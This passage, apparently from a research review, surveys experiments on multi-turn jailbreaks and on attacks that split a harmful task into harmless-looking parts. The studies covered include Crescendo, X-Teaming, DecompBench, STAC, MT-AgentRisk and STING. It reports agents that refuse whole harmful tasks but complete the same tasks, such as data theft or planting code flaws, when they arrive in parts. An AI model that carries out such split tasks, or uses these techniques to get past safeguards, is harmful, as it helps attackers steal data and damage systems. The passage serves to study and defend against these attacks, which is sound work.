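The team first gave each attack the budget its inventors had used, up to 50 exchanges with the model. They then limited each attack to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. They used two yes-or-no judges, from Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door, and a five-point judge like those in ActorBreaker and X-Teaming. One comparison counted an attack as successful if its own judge did, and the other required all three judges to agree. The table gives the success rates against GPT-4o in per cent.

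| Attack | Own budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Own budget, all three judges | Limited budget, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 59.8 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 |

Crescendo, the oldest of the well-known programs, moved from fourth place to first. It also came first on both Llama models, while X-Teaming led on GPT-5 with 25.2 per cent. On GPT-5, Chain of Attack fell from 81.1 per cent under its own rules to 11.3 per cent with both controls, a larger drop than on GPT-4o.

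The attacks' success rates fall for different reasons. ActorBreaker starts again with a new plan when a conversation fails, and without restarts its rate drops from 64.8 to 30.8 per cent. X-Teaming also restarts, and Chain of Attack repeatedly backs up, so both lose some of their advantage under a limited budget. Foot-in-the-Door loses only 7.5 percentage points under that budget, but its rate falls from 86.8 to 17.6 per cent when all three judges must agree. Its own judge gives it unusually high ratings. In a further test, the judge from Chain of Attack counted less than half as many successes for Foot-in-the-Door, although the two judges gave similar rates for the other attacks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge designed alongside an attack may become too closely fitted to it.

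Crescendo's small rise under the limited budget is probably due to chance, since fewer tries should not help an attacker. Differences of a few points between attacks may also be due to chance.

The strictest column, which counts a success only when all three judges agree, may differ from the true success rate. It leaves out any real success that even one judge misses, and Zhang and colleagues had no human labels to show how often this happened. Judges can also agree and be wrong, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* found for several kinds of harmful request. An attack that uses its own judge to decide when to stop may also stop at a reply that a stricter judge rejects, when it could have continued. The rates under all three judges may therefore understate what Foot-in-the-Door could achieve with a better judge to guide it. Because the rankings depend on the rules used, none of the columns gives a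 final ranking.

Zhang and colleagues then tested which part of an attack most affects its success rate. They replaced Crescendo's parts one at a time with the equivalent parts of other attacks, keeping the budget, models and judges fixed. The part that writes the attacker's messages accounted for most of the variation, and replacing it sharply reduced Crescendo's success rate. The part that revises a failed message and the part that decides whether to continue, retry or restart had more moderate effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming may lead because both write each message after receiving the model's last reply. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the SEMA attacker plans every message in advance and outperformed both in its developers' tests.

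Another experiment compared X-Teaming, which uses a different plan for each run, with Crescendo, which repeats one general plan and relies on randomness to vary the conversations. Both methods had the same rules for revising and retrying, and each could make up to 15 runs. Crescendo improved faster at first, but both ended with similar success rates, so repeating one good plan was about as effective as inventing many.

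Finally, the team combined the strongest parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming. The combination outperformed both on 19 of 21 models. On the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Crescendo alone did better. This supports the analysis of the parts, which correctly predicted that the combination would be stronger. But the team used only the five-point judge for this test, even though their results show how much a rate can depend on the judge.

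### How much history a finished attack needs

Even when budgets and judges are fair, an attack success rate doesn't show what the earlier turns contribute. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) studied this in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* by shortening attacks that had already worked. They removed messages from the start of a conversation and sent the remaining ones, unchanged, in a new session where the model wrote fresh replies. The "effective horizon" is the smallest number of final messages that reproduces the original result.

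Let v_j be the judge's score at turn j of the original conversation, and let w_k be the score when only the last k messages up to that turn are replayed. If ε is the largest drop in score that the researchers accept, then:

H = min { k : w_k ≥ v_j - ε }, for k = 1, ..., j

In one five-turn attack with a top score of 5, for example, replaying only the last message scored 4, and replaying the last two scored 5. The effective horizon was therefore two messages, and its ratio to the full length was 0.4. The horizon is undefined if even the full sequence fails on replay.

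Wei and colleagues measured this ratio for successful attacks by X-Teaming and by TROJail, an attacker trained with reinforcement learning. For conversations of three or more turns, the average ratio was about 0.5 to 0.6. The largest sample of five-turn attacks, 111 successes by X-Teaming, averaged 0.512, or between two and three of the five messages. For two-turn attacks, the average was 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail. A two-turn attack can only have a ratio of 0.5 or 1, so it follows from these averages that the final message was enough by itself in 54 per cent of X-Teaming's two-turn successes and 64 per cent of TROJail's.

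The method may somewhat underestimate the horizon. Each shortened version gives the attacker another try, and because the model's replies vary, a short version may sometimes succeed by luck. Wei and colleagues suggest running each replay more than once to get more robust estimates.

A more important caveat is that replaying an attack is different from discovering it, because the attacker may have needed the early turns to work out what to ask later. At the furniture shop, a customer might spend the first three of five messages learning that the assistant has a $100 limit and sometimes makes an exception for delivery charges. A friend who already knew this could send only the last two messages, but the customer could not have written those two without the first three.

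TROJail's training offers some evidence that early messages help with discovery. When an attack succeeds, the training normally gives every message in it equal credit. When Wei and colleagues removed this credit from messages before the effective horizon, the trained attackers did better in five of nine tests and worse in the other four. Reducing the credit instead of removing it improved the results in all nine, by an average of 6.9 points. These results would make sense if early messages were useful for finding an attack but less important for carrying it out.

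Sometimes a longer history hinders the attacker. In another experiment, failed X-Teaming attacks on six models received five more turns. Continuing from the end of the failed conversation raised the average success rate by 8.8 points. Returning to the conversation's most promising point raised it by 10.5 points with the full history up to that point, and by 17.4 points with only the part of that history that was necessary in the replay test. The last two figures come from the same starting point, so the difference suggests that the extra history hindered the attack. However, finding the shorter history took additional queries, so the comparison is not perfectly even. X-Teaming offset these queries by succeeding sooner, but ActorBreaker's total rose from 6.1 queries per task to 8.6.

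The same study asks whether a defence has to learn from distant turns. TurnGate is a filter that decides at each turn whether to let the conversation continue or block it. During training, each decision earns a reward, and the original method also credits a decision with the rewards from all later turns. Wei and colleagues limited this to K later turns:

A_i = r_i + r_(i+1) + ... + r_(i+K)

Here r_i is the reward at turn i, and A_i is the training signal for the decision at that turn. With K = 0, each decision is trained only on its own reward.

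Longer reward windows seemed to work better with the filter's original blocking threshold, but the advantage nearly disappeared once the researchers used separate data to choose a suitable threshold for each version. The filter then scored 0.661 with K = 0 and 0.664 with all later rewards included, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines letting harmless conversations through with blocking harmful ones at the right turn. The longer windows had mainly shifted the filter's output scores relative to a fixed threshold, without making it better at recognising harmful turns.

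This result concerns training and does not mean that a filter can ignore the conversation history, because every version of TurnGate received the full conversation when making its decisions. The experiment used one small model and one training run per version, but it suggests that developers could train such a filter with simpler rewards than its designers assumed.

### Whole conversations in a single message

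If an attack depends more on the order and content of the attacker's messages than on the exchange itself, it should still work when those messages are combined into one. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the 537 successful conversations that human red-teamers produced in the 2024 study of defended Llama models. It used three fixed formats to condense the attacker's side of each conversation into a single message, then tried those messages on four models.

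The condensed attacks succeeded in 70.6 to 95.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points. These figures count a case as a success if any of the three condensed formats worked, while the original conversation had one try, so part of the advantage comes from repeated tries. For GPT-4o, the original conversations succeeded in 71.5 per cent of cases, the individual formats in 68.2, 81.4 and 85.8 per cent, and the best of the three in 89.0 per cent. For Llama-3-70B, all three formats did worse than the original conversations, by 3.9 to 7.8 points. Across the four models, six of the twelve individual format results were higher than the original and six were lower.

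Many of these attacks thus kept most of their effectiveness when condensed into a single message, but the evidence that condensing makes them more effective is weak. Replies also counted as harmful if the judge scored them 0.25 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Replies with the maximum score became less common in ten of the twelve comparisons, so the condensed attacks often obtained a less complete answer.

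Some tactics did need the conversation. For instance, an attack that builds on the model's refusal loses its purpose if the model has not refused. The original conversations in this experiment were not adaptive either, because the red-teamers had written them for other models and the researchers replayed them unchanged. The study therefore compares two formats for a finished attack. The red-teamers had found their material by talking to a model, and the study does not test whether an attacker who sent only single messages would have found it too.

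The result means that a long message can be as risky as a long conversation. A filter that looks for escalation between turns cannot detect it when the entire sequence arrives in one message.

### Search, context or both

"Multi-turn" can refer to a search, in which the attacker keeps trying until something works, or to turns that supply context the model must have before it will comply. In the swear-word experiment, adding an earlier question made the model far more likely to comply with the same final message, which is an effect of context. Llama 2 complied with an unchanged request after repeated refusals in separate sessions, with no earlier context, so that success came entirely from the search.

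Many attacks use both. STAR still succeeded on most of its tasks without the conversation history, though on fewer than with it.

To separate the two, researchers have to give the attacker the same number of tries with and without a shared history. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) comes close by allowing multi-turn attackers one conversation of up to five turns and adjusting single-turn attackers to make roughly the same number of calls to the model. One single-turn attacker can revise its message up to five times in response to the replies, but the model never receives the earlier versions. Similarly, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, only the attacker remembers earlier attempts.

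Other controls are less complete. *MultiBreak* compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same goals, with one attempt each, and finds that the multi-turn attacks expose more failures. However, a different program wrote the single-turn messages, so writing quality may also differ. In *SoK*, Li and colleagues compare an escalating conversation with one of similar length in which the attacker keeps rephrasing the same refused request. This tests whether length alone can explain an attack's success. But the rephrasing conversation fills up with refusals, and STAR's developers found that a refusal in the history makes compliance less likely. A third group, in which each rephrased request starts a fresh session, would show how much of the difference comes from the escalating conversation's helpful context and how much from the absence of those refusals.

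The distinction affects which defences make sense. If an attack works mainly by search, an operator can limit the number of tries or look for repeated attempts across sessions. If it works by context, a filter has to examine the conversation history, or the agent has to make sensitive decisions without relying on what it agreed to earlier. Limits on tries mainly protect against the person who discovers an attack. Once the furniture shop's customer has found two messages that work, anyone who copies them may need only one short conversation.

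## Experiments that split a harmful task into harmless parts

A payroll assistant is allowed to give out average salaries but not any one person's salary. A user asks for the average salary of a five-person team, and the answer is 60,000. The user then asks for the average of everyone on the team except Dana, and the answer is 55,000. The five people earn 300,000 in total and the four without Dana earn 220,000, so the user can work out that Dana earns 80,000, even though the assistant followed its rule both times.

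Escalation and reframing make a model more willing to grant a forbidden request, but an attacker who uses decomposition may never make one. Training the payroll assistant to refuse more firmly wouldn't help, because neither question deserved a refusal. There is also no easy equivalent of the furniture shop's cap on refunds, because adding up what two averages reveal is less straightforward than adding up four payments of $50.

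### Information that leaks from safe answers

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a way to do the adding up. They measure what the attacker has learned instead of judging whether any reply is harmful. Let q be the question the attacker wants to answer, a* the correct answer, and h the record of the attacker's exchanges with the model. The attacker gives the correct answer a probability of p(a* | q) before the exchanges and p(a* | h, q) after them. The "impermissible information leakage" is then:

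IIL = p(a* | h, q) × log [ p(a* | h, q) / p(a* | q) ]

Suppose the user knew that Dana was on one of four pay grades and thought them equally likely. The two averages raise the probability of the right grade from 0.25 to 1, so the leakage is 1 × log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. The first factor in the formula keeps the leakage small when a guess remains unlikely. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 gives a leakage of 1.98, while a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, also ninefold, gives only 0.02.

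The researchers tested the idea with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. A small attacking model broke each question into subquestions, sent them to a larger model, and used the replies to choose an answer. A safety filter, Llama Guard 3, checked every message and reply. For comparison, the same attackers used PAIR, a jailbreak program that keeps revising a request until the target model complies.

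Splitting leaked more information than PAIR in all four comparisons. On the biology questions, average leakage was 0.95 for splitting and 0.43 for PAIR with Mistral 7B as the attacker, and 0.59 and 0.28 with Llama 3.1 8B. On the chemistry questions, the gap with Mistral (0.48 against 0.32) was small enough that chance could easily explain it. The filter also flagged fewer exchanges in splitting attacks, an average of 0.03 to 0.34 per attack (typically six exchanges long), compared with 0.13 to 2.07 per PAIR attack.

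The comparison put PAIR at a disadvantage because the researchers had picked questions that the filter flagged as unsafe, and PAIR had to get something close to the original question past that same filter. Choosing the right option in a test is also weak evidence of being able to cause harm.

The theoretical half of the work asks what a provider could do about leakage. One option is to withhold some replies at random. Let ε be the most leakage the provider will accept from one exchange, on average, and L the leakage from the worst possible exchange. The model returns its reply with probability t and an empty message otherwise, where:

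t = min(ε / L, 1)

If L is 1 and ε is 0.1, the model answers one request in ten, so an innocent user whose requests fall under the rule gets a tenth of the benefit. If an attacker can ask ten questions and the total leakage has to stay within 0.1, each exchange can leak only 0.01, so the model answers one request in a hundred.

Even this arithmetic assumes that leaks add up. Glukhov and colleagues prove that, in general, the leakage from k exchanges is at most k × ε plus further terms for how the replies depend on one another. Those terms disappear if the replies are independent once the secret is known. In Dana's case the replies are still dependent, because anyone who knows Dana's salary and the first average can calculate the second. Each average alone reveals very little about Dana's salary, but together they reveal it exactly, so nearly all of the leakage is in the extra terms, which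 a limit on each answer would miss.

The team also proves that, under any such defence, an innocent user can learn a lot only if the knowledge they want differs from the dangerous knowledge, or if the replies push an attacker towards a harmless conclusion. The theorem does not show how often useful and dangerous knowledge overlap, which determines how much a defence would limit innocent users in practice. A provider would also need a list of dangerous questions and some idea of what attackers already know, since L depends on both. The theory explains why checking answers one by one cannot guarantee safety, but it is far from a working defence.

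### Combinations of models that are each safe

An attacker can also divide the work between models, giving the difficult but harmless part to a capable model and the easy but harmful part to a weaker model that is less likely to refuse. For example, someone who wants a rude letter in elegant French could ask the capable model for a polite letter and have the weaker one add the insults. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this approach in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*.

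In the main experiment, the attacker wanted working code that contained a particular security flaw for each of 300 tasks. Claude 3 Opus wrote a secure program, and Llama 2 70B then edited the flaw into it. This combination succeeded on 42.7 per cent of the tasks, as judged by GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus alone succeeded on none. Llama 2 70B alone succeeded on 2.0 per cent when given the whole task and on 3.3 per cent when it did both steps.

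The last figure is an important control because it shows that splitting the task contributed little here, and that the gain came from using the stronger model's skill. Two other weak models did worse when they carried out both steps themselves. Mistral 7B fell from 24.3 to 17.0 per cent and Mixtral 8x7B from 25.3 to 16.3 per cent. Combined with Claude 3 Opus, they reached 49.7 and 31.3 per cent, so the benefit of adding a stronger model varies considerably.

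When a task had no obvious way to be split, the weak model invented three related but harmless tasks, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. On 130 requests for hacking scripts, this method raised Mixtral's success rate from 10.8 to 21.5 per cent.

A language model wrote the coding and hacking tasks and another judged the results, which Jones and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. But they labelled the results of a separate experiment with image generators by hand and found the same pattern. Two generators combined produced the forbidden images in 14 to 54 per cent of attempts, depending on the type of scene, while neither did so in more than 12 per cent alone.

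A developer who tested only Claude 3 Opus on the coding tasks would have concluded that it was safe. That would have been true of the model's own output, since it was asked for secure programs and wrote them. The developer could not have blocked the attack without also making the model refuse ordinary programming work, the same trade-off between safety and usefulness that the leakage theory describes.

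### DecompBench

In these experiments, the attacker wanted a text or an answer and assembled it from the pieces. When the target is an agent, the pieces can instead come together in the files and databases it changes. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents will carry out a harmful task that arrives in parts.

The researchers designed the tasks to be divisible. They first listed 335 actions available in a simulated workplace, such as querying a database or posting a message. They then wrote 101 outlines of harmful tasks by hand, in eight categories that include data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. Each outline is a directed acyclic graph, a diagram with arrows from each step to any later steps that need its result. To arrange a meeting, for example, an assistant looks up when people are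 free and which rooms are free, uses both results to book a slot, and then sends the invitations.

A program filled in the outlines with specific actions. One language model rejected implausible combinations, another described each remaining task as a request, and the researchers checked the results. This produced 253 tasks, which use between one and seven services each. The design has four criteria:

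- The whole task is harmful.
- It requires several steps that depend on one another.
- Each part is harmless on its own, and the parts together complete the task.
- The whole task is too difficult for a weak model without safeguards.

GPT-4o then divided each task into three to nine parts, six on average. The agents received each task once as a single message and once as separate parts, one at a time. The researchers cleared the conversation history after each part to imitate an attacker who uses several accounts. Files and database entries from earlier parts remained in the environment, but nothing else carried over.

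Each task had a list of checkpoints, such as whether a certain row was in a database. Fixed rules decided about 75 per cent of the checkpoints, and GPT-4o helped judge the rest. An attack counted as complete only if it passed every checkpoint. If the agent refused any part, the task counted as refused. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Agent | Refused, whole task | Refused, split task | Completed, whole task | Completed, split task |
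|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

Six of the seven agents refused at least 88.3 per cent of the whole tasks and at most 16.6 per cent of the split ones. The same six completed at most 2.8 per cent of the whole tasks, but between 42.7 and 68.3 per cent of the split ones. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused few tasks in either form, so splitting them could not lower its refusal rate as much.

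As a control for the fourth criterion, the researchers gave the whole tasks to a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. If a weak model without safeguards could do a whole task, an attacker would have no reason to split it up for a better-defended agent. The model refused none of the 253 tasks but completed none, and it passed only 5.9 per cent of the checkpoints, so the tasks evidently require skill as well as willingness. But this is one small model from 2024, and a larger open-weight model with its refusals removed might succeed. Qwen3-Coder-30B, which is also open-weight, completed 15.7 per cent of the whole tasks with its safeguards in place.

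### Why some split tasks still fail

Refusals account for only 2.8 to 32.1 per cent of the split tasks that the agents failed to complete. In the other failures, the agent tried and made a mistake. The most common mistake for four of the seven agents was misusing a service, for example by sending a malformed database command. In one case, the agent misread a colleague's reply and passed on the wrong value, which every later part used. An attacker who clears the history takes on this risk, because later sessions have no record of what the earlier one was supposed to produce.

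A failed attack can still do damage. GPT-5-mini fully completed 68.3 per cent of the split tasks but passed 87.4 per cent of the checkpoints. In 57 per cent of its failures, the first mistake came in the last third of the sequence, after the agent had carried out most of the earlier parts.

Oddly, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol completed fewer split tasks than the smaller models from the same companies. After reading the trajectories, Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, but caution also seems to have contributed. In their results, GPT-5.6-sol completed 20.0 percentage points fewer tasks than GPT-5-mini, and additional refusals account for 10.9 of those points. Additional refusals also account for 8.4 points of the 25.4-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Caution could explain more of both gaps, because the researchers counted only explicit refusals. If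 an agent became suspicious and did less than the message asked without saying so, they would have counted that as an execution error.

### What else changed when the tasks were split

In DecompBench, the message with the whole task states only the goal, while the split version spells out a plan for reaching it. This probably made the split tasks easier. In each run, there were about 30 whole tasks that GPT-5-mini did not refuse, but it completed none of them. The rise in completed attacks when tasks are split therefore reflects both fewer refusals and the benefit of having a plan. Testing agents on similarly structured harmless tasks, both whole and split, would show how much the plan helps. Until someone does this, the refusal rates are better evidence about safeguards than the completion rates.

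The wording also changed, because the whole task names the harmful act bluntly while the parts use neutral language and begin with a routine business reason, which is a form of reframing. A single message with the same neutral wording might also have drawn fewer refusals. *Magnet*'s comparison of three ways to deliver the same parts could help separate these effects.

Some of the parts are also harmless only in a limited sense. When the researchers filled in the names of real tables and users, neutral steps began to look harmful, so GPT-4o had to disguise some of them. A part may also refer to material from an earlier part without describing what the material does. The question about a team's average salary is harmless even under close examination, but whether a request to use a file is harmless depends on the file.

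Three safety filters checked each of the 1,522 parts on its own and labelled 96.5 to 97.3 per cent of them harmless, which left an average of 41 to 53 suspicious parts, depending on the filter. If each suspicious part belonged to a different task, this kind of checking could have interrupted 16 to 21 per cent of the attacks. A human reviewer mostly agreed with the filters on a sample of 150 parts.

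DecompBench also has no condition in which the parts arrive in one continuous conversation, so it cannot show how much clearing the history contributed. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) provides some evidence on this from programming agents. It split the task of introducing a security flaw into three routine work tickets and tested nine agents on 199 such chains. Between 53 and 86 per cent of the chains ended in code with a flaw that a test program could exploit, and the agents refused only twice. When the agents had the full context, the gap between the staged and direct requests shrank by only about half. Forgetting earlier tickets therefore explains some of the effect, but many agents failed to connect the tickets even when all of them were in context.

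### STAC and chains of tool calls

In DecompBench, the harm is spread over the whole sequence. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) studied chains of tool calls in which only the last call is harmful, and it is harmful because of the calls before it. For example, deleting a copy of a photo is harmless if the original still exists, but it destroys the only remaining copy if an earlier call deleted the original.

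An automated system planned chains of two to six tool calls and ran each call in a simulated environment, so that it could repair or discard chains that didn't work. The final set has 483 cases in settings such as banking, travel and office work. The attacker, GPT-4.1, then had up to three turns to get the agent to make the last call. Across eight models, the attacker's average success rate was 80.0 per cent after the first turn and 91.2 per cent after the third. Explicit refusals were rare. The final rate was above 90 per cent for seven of the models and 77.8 per cent for the eighth, Magistral-Small. Li and colleagues attribute the lower rate to that model's limited ability rather than caution.

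These success rates cover only the last step of each attack, which was the only live one. The system wrote the earlier turns in advance, including the agent's cooperative replies, and gave them to the model as its own history. The researchers argue that a real attacker could plant a false history by taking over an account or by using software that accepts old message logs. That is possible, but an attacker in an ordinary chat window would have to get through every earlier step first, and some of those attempts would fail.

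To measure the history's effect, the team removed it and asked for the same final result in a single message. On 390 of the cases, success fell from 95.1 to 72.8 per cent. The full attack had up to three turns for the last call and the single message had one try, so repeated tries may explain a few points of the gap. More surprisingly, most of the actions needed no preparation, and the agents refused only 0.5 per cent of the single messages. The models had apparently not learned to treat such actions as dangerous. Six of the seven agents in DecompBench refused most of its harmful tasks when given them whole, but the two studies tested different models, so the contrast may come from the models as well as the tasks.

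The attacker also had descriptions of all the tools, the data in the environment and its starting state, much as an insider might. In a further test with real file and browser tools, it had only the tool descriptions and had to discover the rest. Against GPT-4.1, it succeeded on 35.5 per cent of 32 tasks (roughly 11) when it used chains that the system had prepared and checked beforehand, and on 12.5 per cent (4) when it had to improvise. The drop from 95.1 per cent is large, but the sample is small and the tasks were different, so it does not cleanly measure how much inside knowledge helps.

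### MT-AgentRisk and tasks that were not made to be split

*Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents MT-AgentRisk, a set of 365 tasks that takes the opposite approach to DecompBench. Most of the tasks come from existing collections of harmful single-turn requests for agents that use files, databases, browsers and other tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 converted each request into a conversation of two to seven turns (3.19 on average), and the agent kept the full history throughout.

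Only 30.4 per cent of the conversions split the harmful task into parts. The other 69.6 per cent keep it whole and disguise it through indirection, for example by using an innocent name introduced in an earlier turn. The benchmark's headline results therefore mainly reflect disguised tasks. This may matter less than it seems, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 69.4 per cent of the split tasks and 73.2 per cent of the disguised ones, a difference within the margin of error.

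The six models' average completion rate was 16 percentage points higher in the multi-turn form. The increase ranged from 8.8 points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 27.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which went from about 45 to 72 per cent. GPT-5.2 was the most resistant, completing 51 per cent of tasks in the multi-turn form. In another test, on 70 tasks, the researchers inserted unrelated errands between the original turns. Success rose as the conversation grew longer, so length alone seems to weaken an agent's caution somewhat. Dividing the task itself into more turns raised success further.

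Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, reran the MT-AgentRisk benchmark on six open-weight models while developing a defence. Without the defence, the attacks succeeded 84 per cent of the time on average. They note that every turn in an MT-AgentRisk conversation advances the harm. In another benchmark they used, only about a quarter of each trajectory shows any sign of an attack. A monitor may therefore do well on MT-AgentRisk because its attacks are unusually easy to detect.

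### How the construction of a benchmark changes its results

Kothamasu and colleagues also ran three of their agents on MT-AgentRisk. With GPT-5-mini, splitting the tasks raised the share of attacks completed from 32.6 to 48.5 per cent, a gain of 15.9 points, compared with 68.3 points on DecompBench. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed much the same pattern. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B, the gain was larger on MT-AgentRisk (21.1 points) than on DecompBench (16.3 points).

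Much of this depends on how the agent handles the whole tasks. GPT-5-mini refused 46.0 per cent of the whole tasks in MT-AgentRisk and completed a third of them, so splitting could raise its completion rate less. The whole tasks in DecompBench are more openly harmful and more difficult, so an agent with good refusal training completes almost none of them, and splitting can raise its rate much further. Qwen3-Coder-30B refuses little in either benchmark, and for such an agent the difficulty of the tasks matters more than how well the parts hide the harm. A large gain on DecompBench is therefore partly a sign of good refusal training, and an agent that complied with every whole task could show no gain.

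Some harmful requests cannot be split into harmless parts. If the forbidden act is a single step, such as sending one file to an outsider, an attacker can only disguise it. Collections of single-turn requests contain many short tasks of this kind, which may be why so many of the MT-AgentRisk conversions use indirection. GPT-5-mini still refused 24.4 per cent of the MT-AgentRisk tasks after conversion, compared with 5.7 per cent of the split tasks in DecompBench. Perhaps more of the harm remained visible in the individual MT-AgentRisk turns. The MT-AgentRisk agents could also read the earlier turns, which may partly explain their higher refusal rate.

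The STAC team found a similar difference when it applied the MT-AgentRisk method to its own environments. The method succeeded in 53.2 per cent of 124 attempts, and the judge considered 27.4 per cent of its messages harmful, compared with none of STAC's. But the agents refused only 5.6 per cent of the time, so refusals explain little of the gap in success rates. A larger problem seems to have been that many of the plans could not work. The MT-AgentRisk method plans from the tools' documentation, while STAC keeps only chains that have already run successfully, so STAC's success rate covers only attacks tested in advance.

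### How real attackers might split a task

In all three benchmarks, a language model wrote the parts. Li, Yu and colleagues have the most direct evidence on whether people write better or worse ones. They asked four experienced red-teamers to split 25 harmful tasks each, without showing them the benchmark's methods. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rate rose from 39.0 per cent for the whole tasks to 93.0 per cent for the split ones. Replacing Claude with Qwen3-Coder as the model that splits the tasks made little difference. Agents' weakness to split tasks evidently doesn't depend on one model's writing style.

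It is less certain that attackers would know what these programs knew. GPT-4o had the complete harmful task and a description of the workplace, including the names of files, database tables and employees, before it wrote the first part. An outsider would have to find out these details, and could arouse suspicion or make a mistake with each question. Attackers may also start with only a vague aim and choose a target after learning what is there.

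In other ways, the experiments underestimate what an attacker could do. DecompBench fixes all the parts in advance, so one refusal or one badly formed database command can ruin the attack. A human attacker could correct the command after seeing the error message, and could reword a refused part or divide it further. Most failures were execution errors that left earlier changes in place, so a human could probably complete some of the failed attacks, but nobody has measured how many.

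Clearing the history between sessions also represents some attackers' circumstances better than others. Each new session in DecompBench has access to the same files and databases as the last. Strangers who open several accounts with a chatbot company don't usually have this shared access, but an employee does, and so does an intruder with an employee's password, like the criminals who have already used agents for work they divided into innocent-looking pieces. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the attacker carries the results from one model to the next, so no shared workspace is needed.

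All 253 DecompBench tasks are harmful, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often honest work consists of the same parts. A defence that blocked every suspicious combination could score perfectly on it and still be unusable because it also blocked honest work. For example, an accountant whose manager is leaving Dana's post out of next year's budget would ask the payroll assistant for the same two averages.

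## Experiments with attackers who learn from an agent's replies

Some attacks adapt to the agent's replies, unlike the fixed lists of messages in DecompBench. How much adapting helps the attacker depends on the attacker's relationship to the agent and on what each side remembers from one attempt to the next.

### User, author or fellow agent

The customer who haggles with the furniture shop's assistant is its user. Both can draw on the same conversation, including every refusal, until the customer starts a new session.

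An outsider can instead write something that the assistant reads. For example, a supplier might plant an instruction in an invoice and send a different invoice if the instruction fails. The supplier remembers each failure, but the assistant won't if it processes every invoice in a fresh session. However, the supplier will have difficulty finding out why an attempt failed, because the assistant reports to the shop.

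The attacker can also be another agent. A delivery company's agent might write to the assistant to arrange a collection, then ask for other customers' addresses. The assistant has to deal with the delivery company to do its job. The attacking agent may also have practised on thousands of earlier conversations that the assistant has no record of.

### STING

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who are the agent's user. Its program, STING, uses one language model to invent a persona and divide a harmful task into phases. At the furniture shop, one phase might be to get the scratch on record and the next to get a refund approved. A second model then talks to the agent. After each reply, one judge checks for a refusal and another decides whether the phase is complete, and the attacker either tries again or moves on. Each plan gets up to ten turns, and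 STING tries up to ten plans per task. The agent's history restarts with each plan, so refusals do not carry over.

The tasks came from AgentHarm, a public collection of harmful tasks for agents. The team used 44 tasks in four wordings each, for a total of 176. AgentHarm's score runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit for calling the right tools, in the right order and with the right details.

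| Agent | Single prompt | STING, up to 5 plans | STING, up to 10 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

The score roughly doubled for three of the five models. Because the score gives partial credit, this means the agents completed about twice as much of the harmful work. *How attackers persuade AI agents to break the rules*, an announcement by the researchers' university, EPFL, less accurately describes the agents as twice as likely to complete harmful tasks.

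Part of the increase comes from repeated tries, since STING keeps the best score from up to ten plans and the single prompt gets one try. X-Teaming, the chatbot attack program, had up to five plans per task and still scored lower than the single prompts on every model, so extra tries are not enough if the messages don't lead the agent to use its tools. A fairer control would try ten rewordings of the single prompt and keep the best result.

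Talokar and colleagues also measure how quickly an attack succeeds. Let S be the number of the first plan that completes all its phases. The discovery function, Dis(s), is the chance that this happens by plan s, and the summary measure adds up its values:

Dis(s) = P(S ≤ s)

RMJD = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + ... + Dis(10)

RMJD stands for "restricted mean jailbreak discovery". Suppose attacks on two agents both succeed on 40 per cent of tasks within ten plans. If all the successes against one agent come with the first plan, its RMJD is 10 × 0.4 = 4. If those against the other all come with the tenth, its RMJD is 0.4. The two agents would look equally safe by their ordinary success rates. RMJD counts plans, not turns, so it doesn't measure how long a conversation the attacker needs.

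STING's successes also include some attempts that involve little harmful action. When the prompts did not name the tools, STING completed every phase in 49.8 per cent of attempts on GPT-5.1, but the agent's average AgentHarm score was only 31.4. Some agents satisfied a phase by writing an answer from their own knowledge when the task called for a tool.

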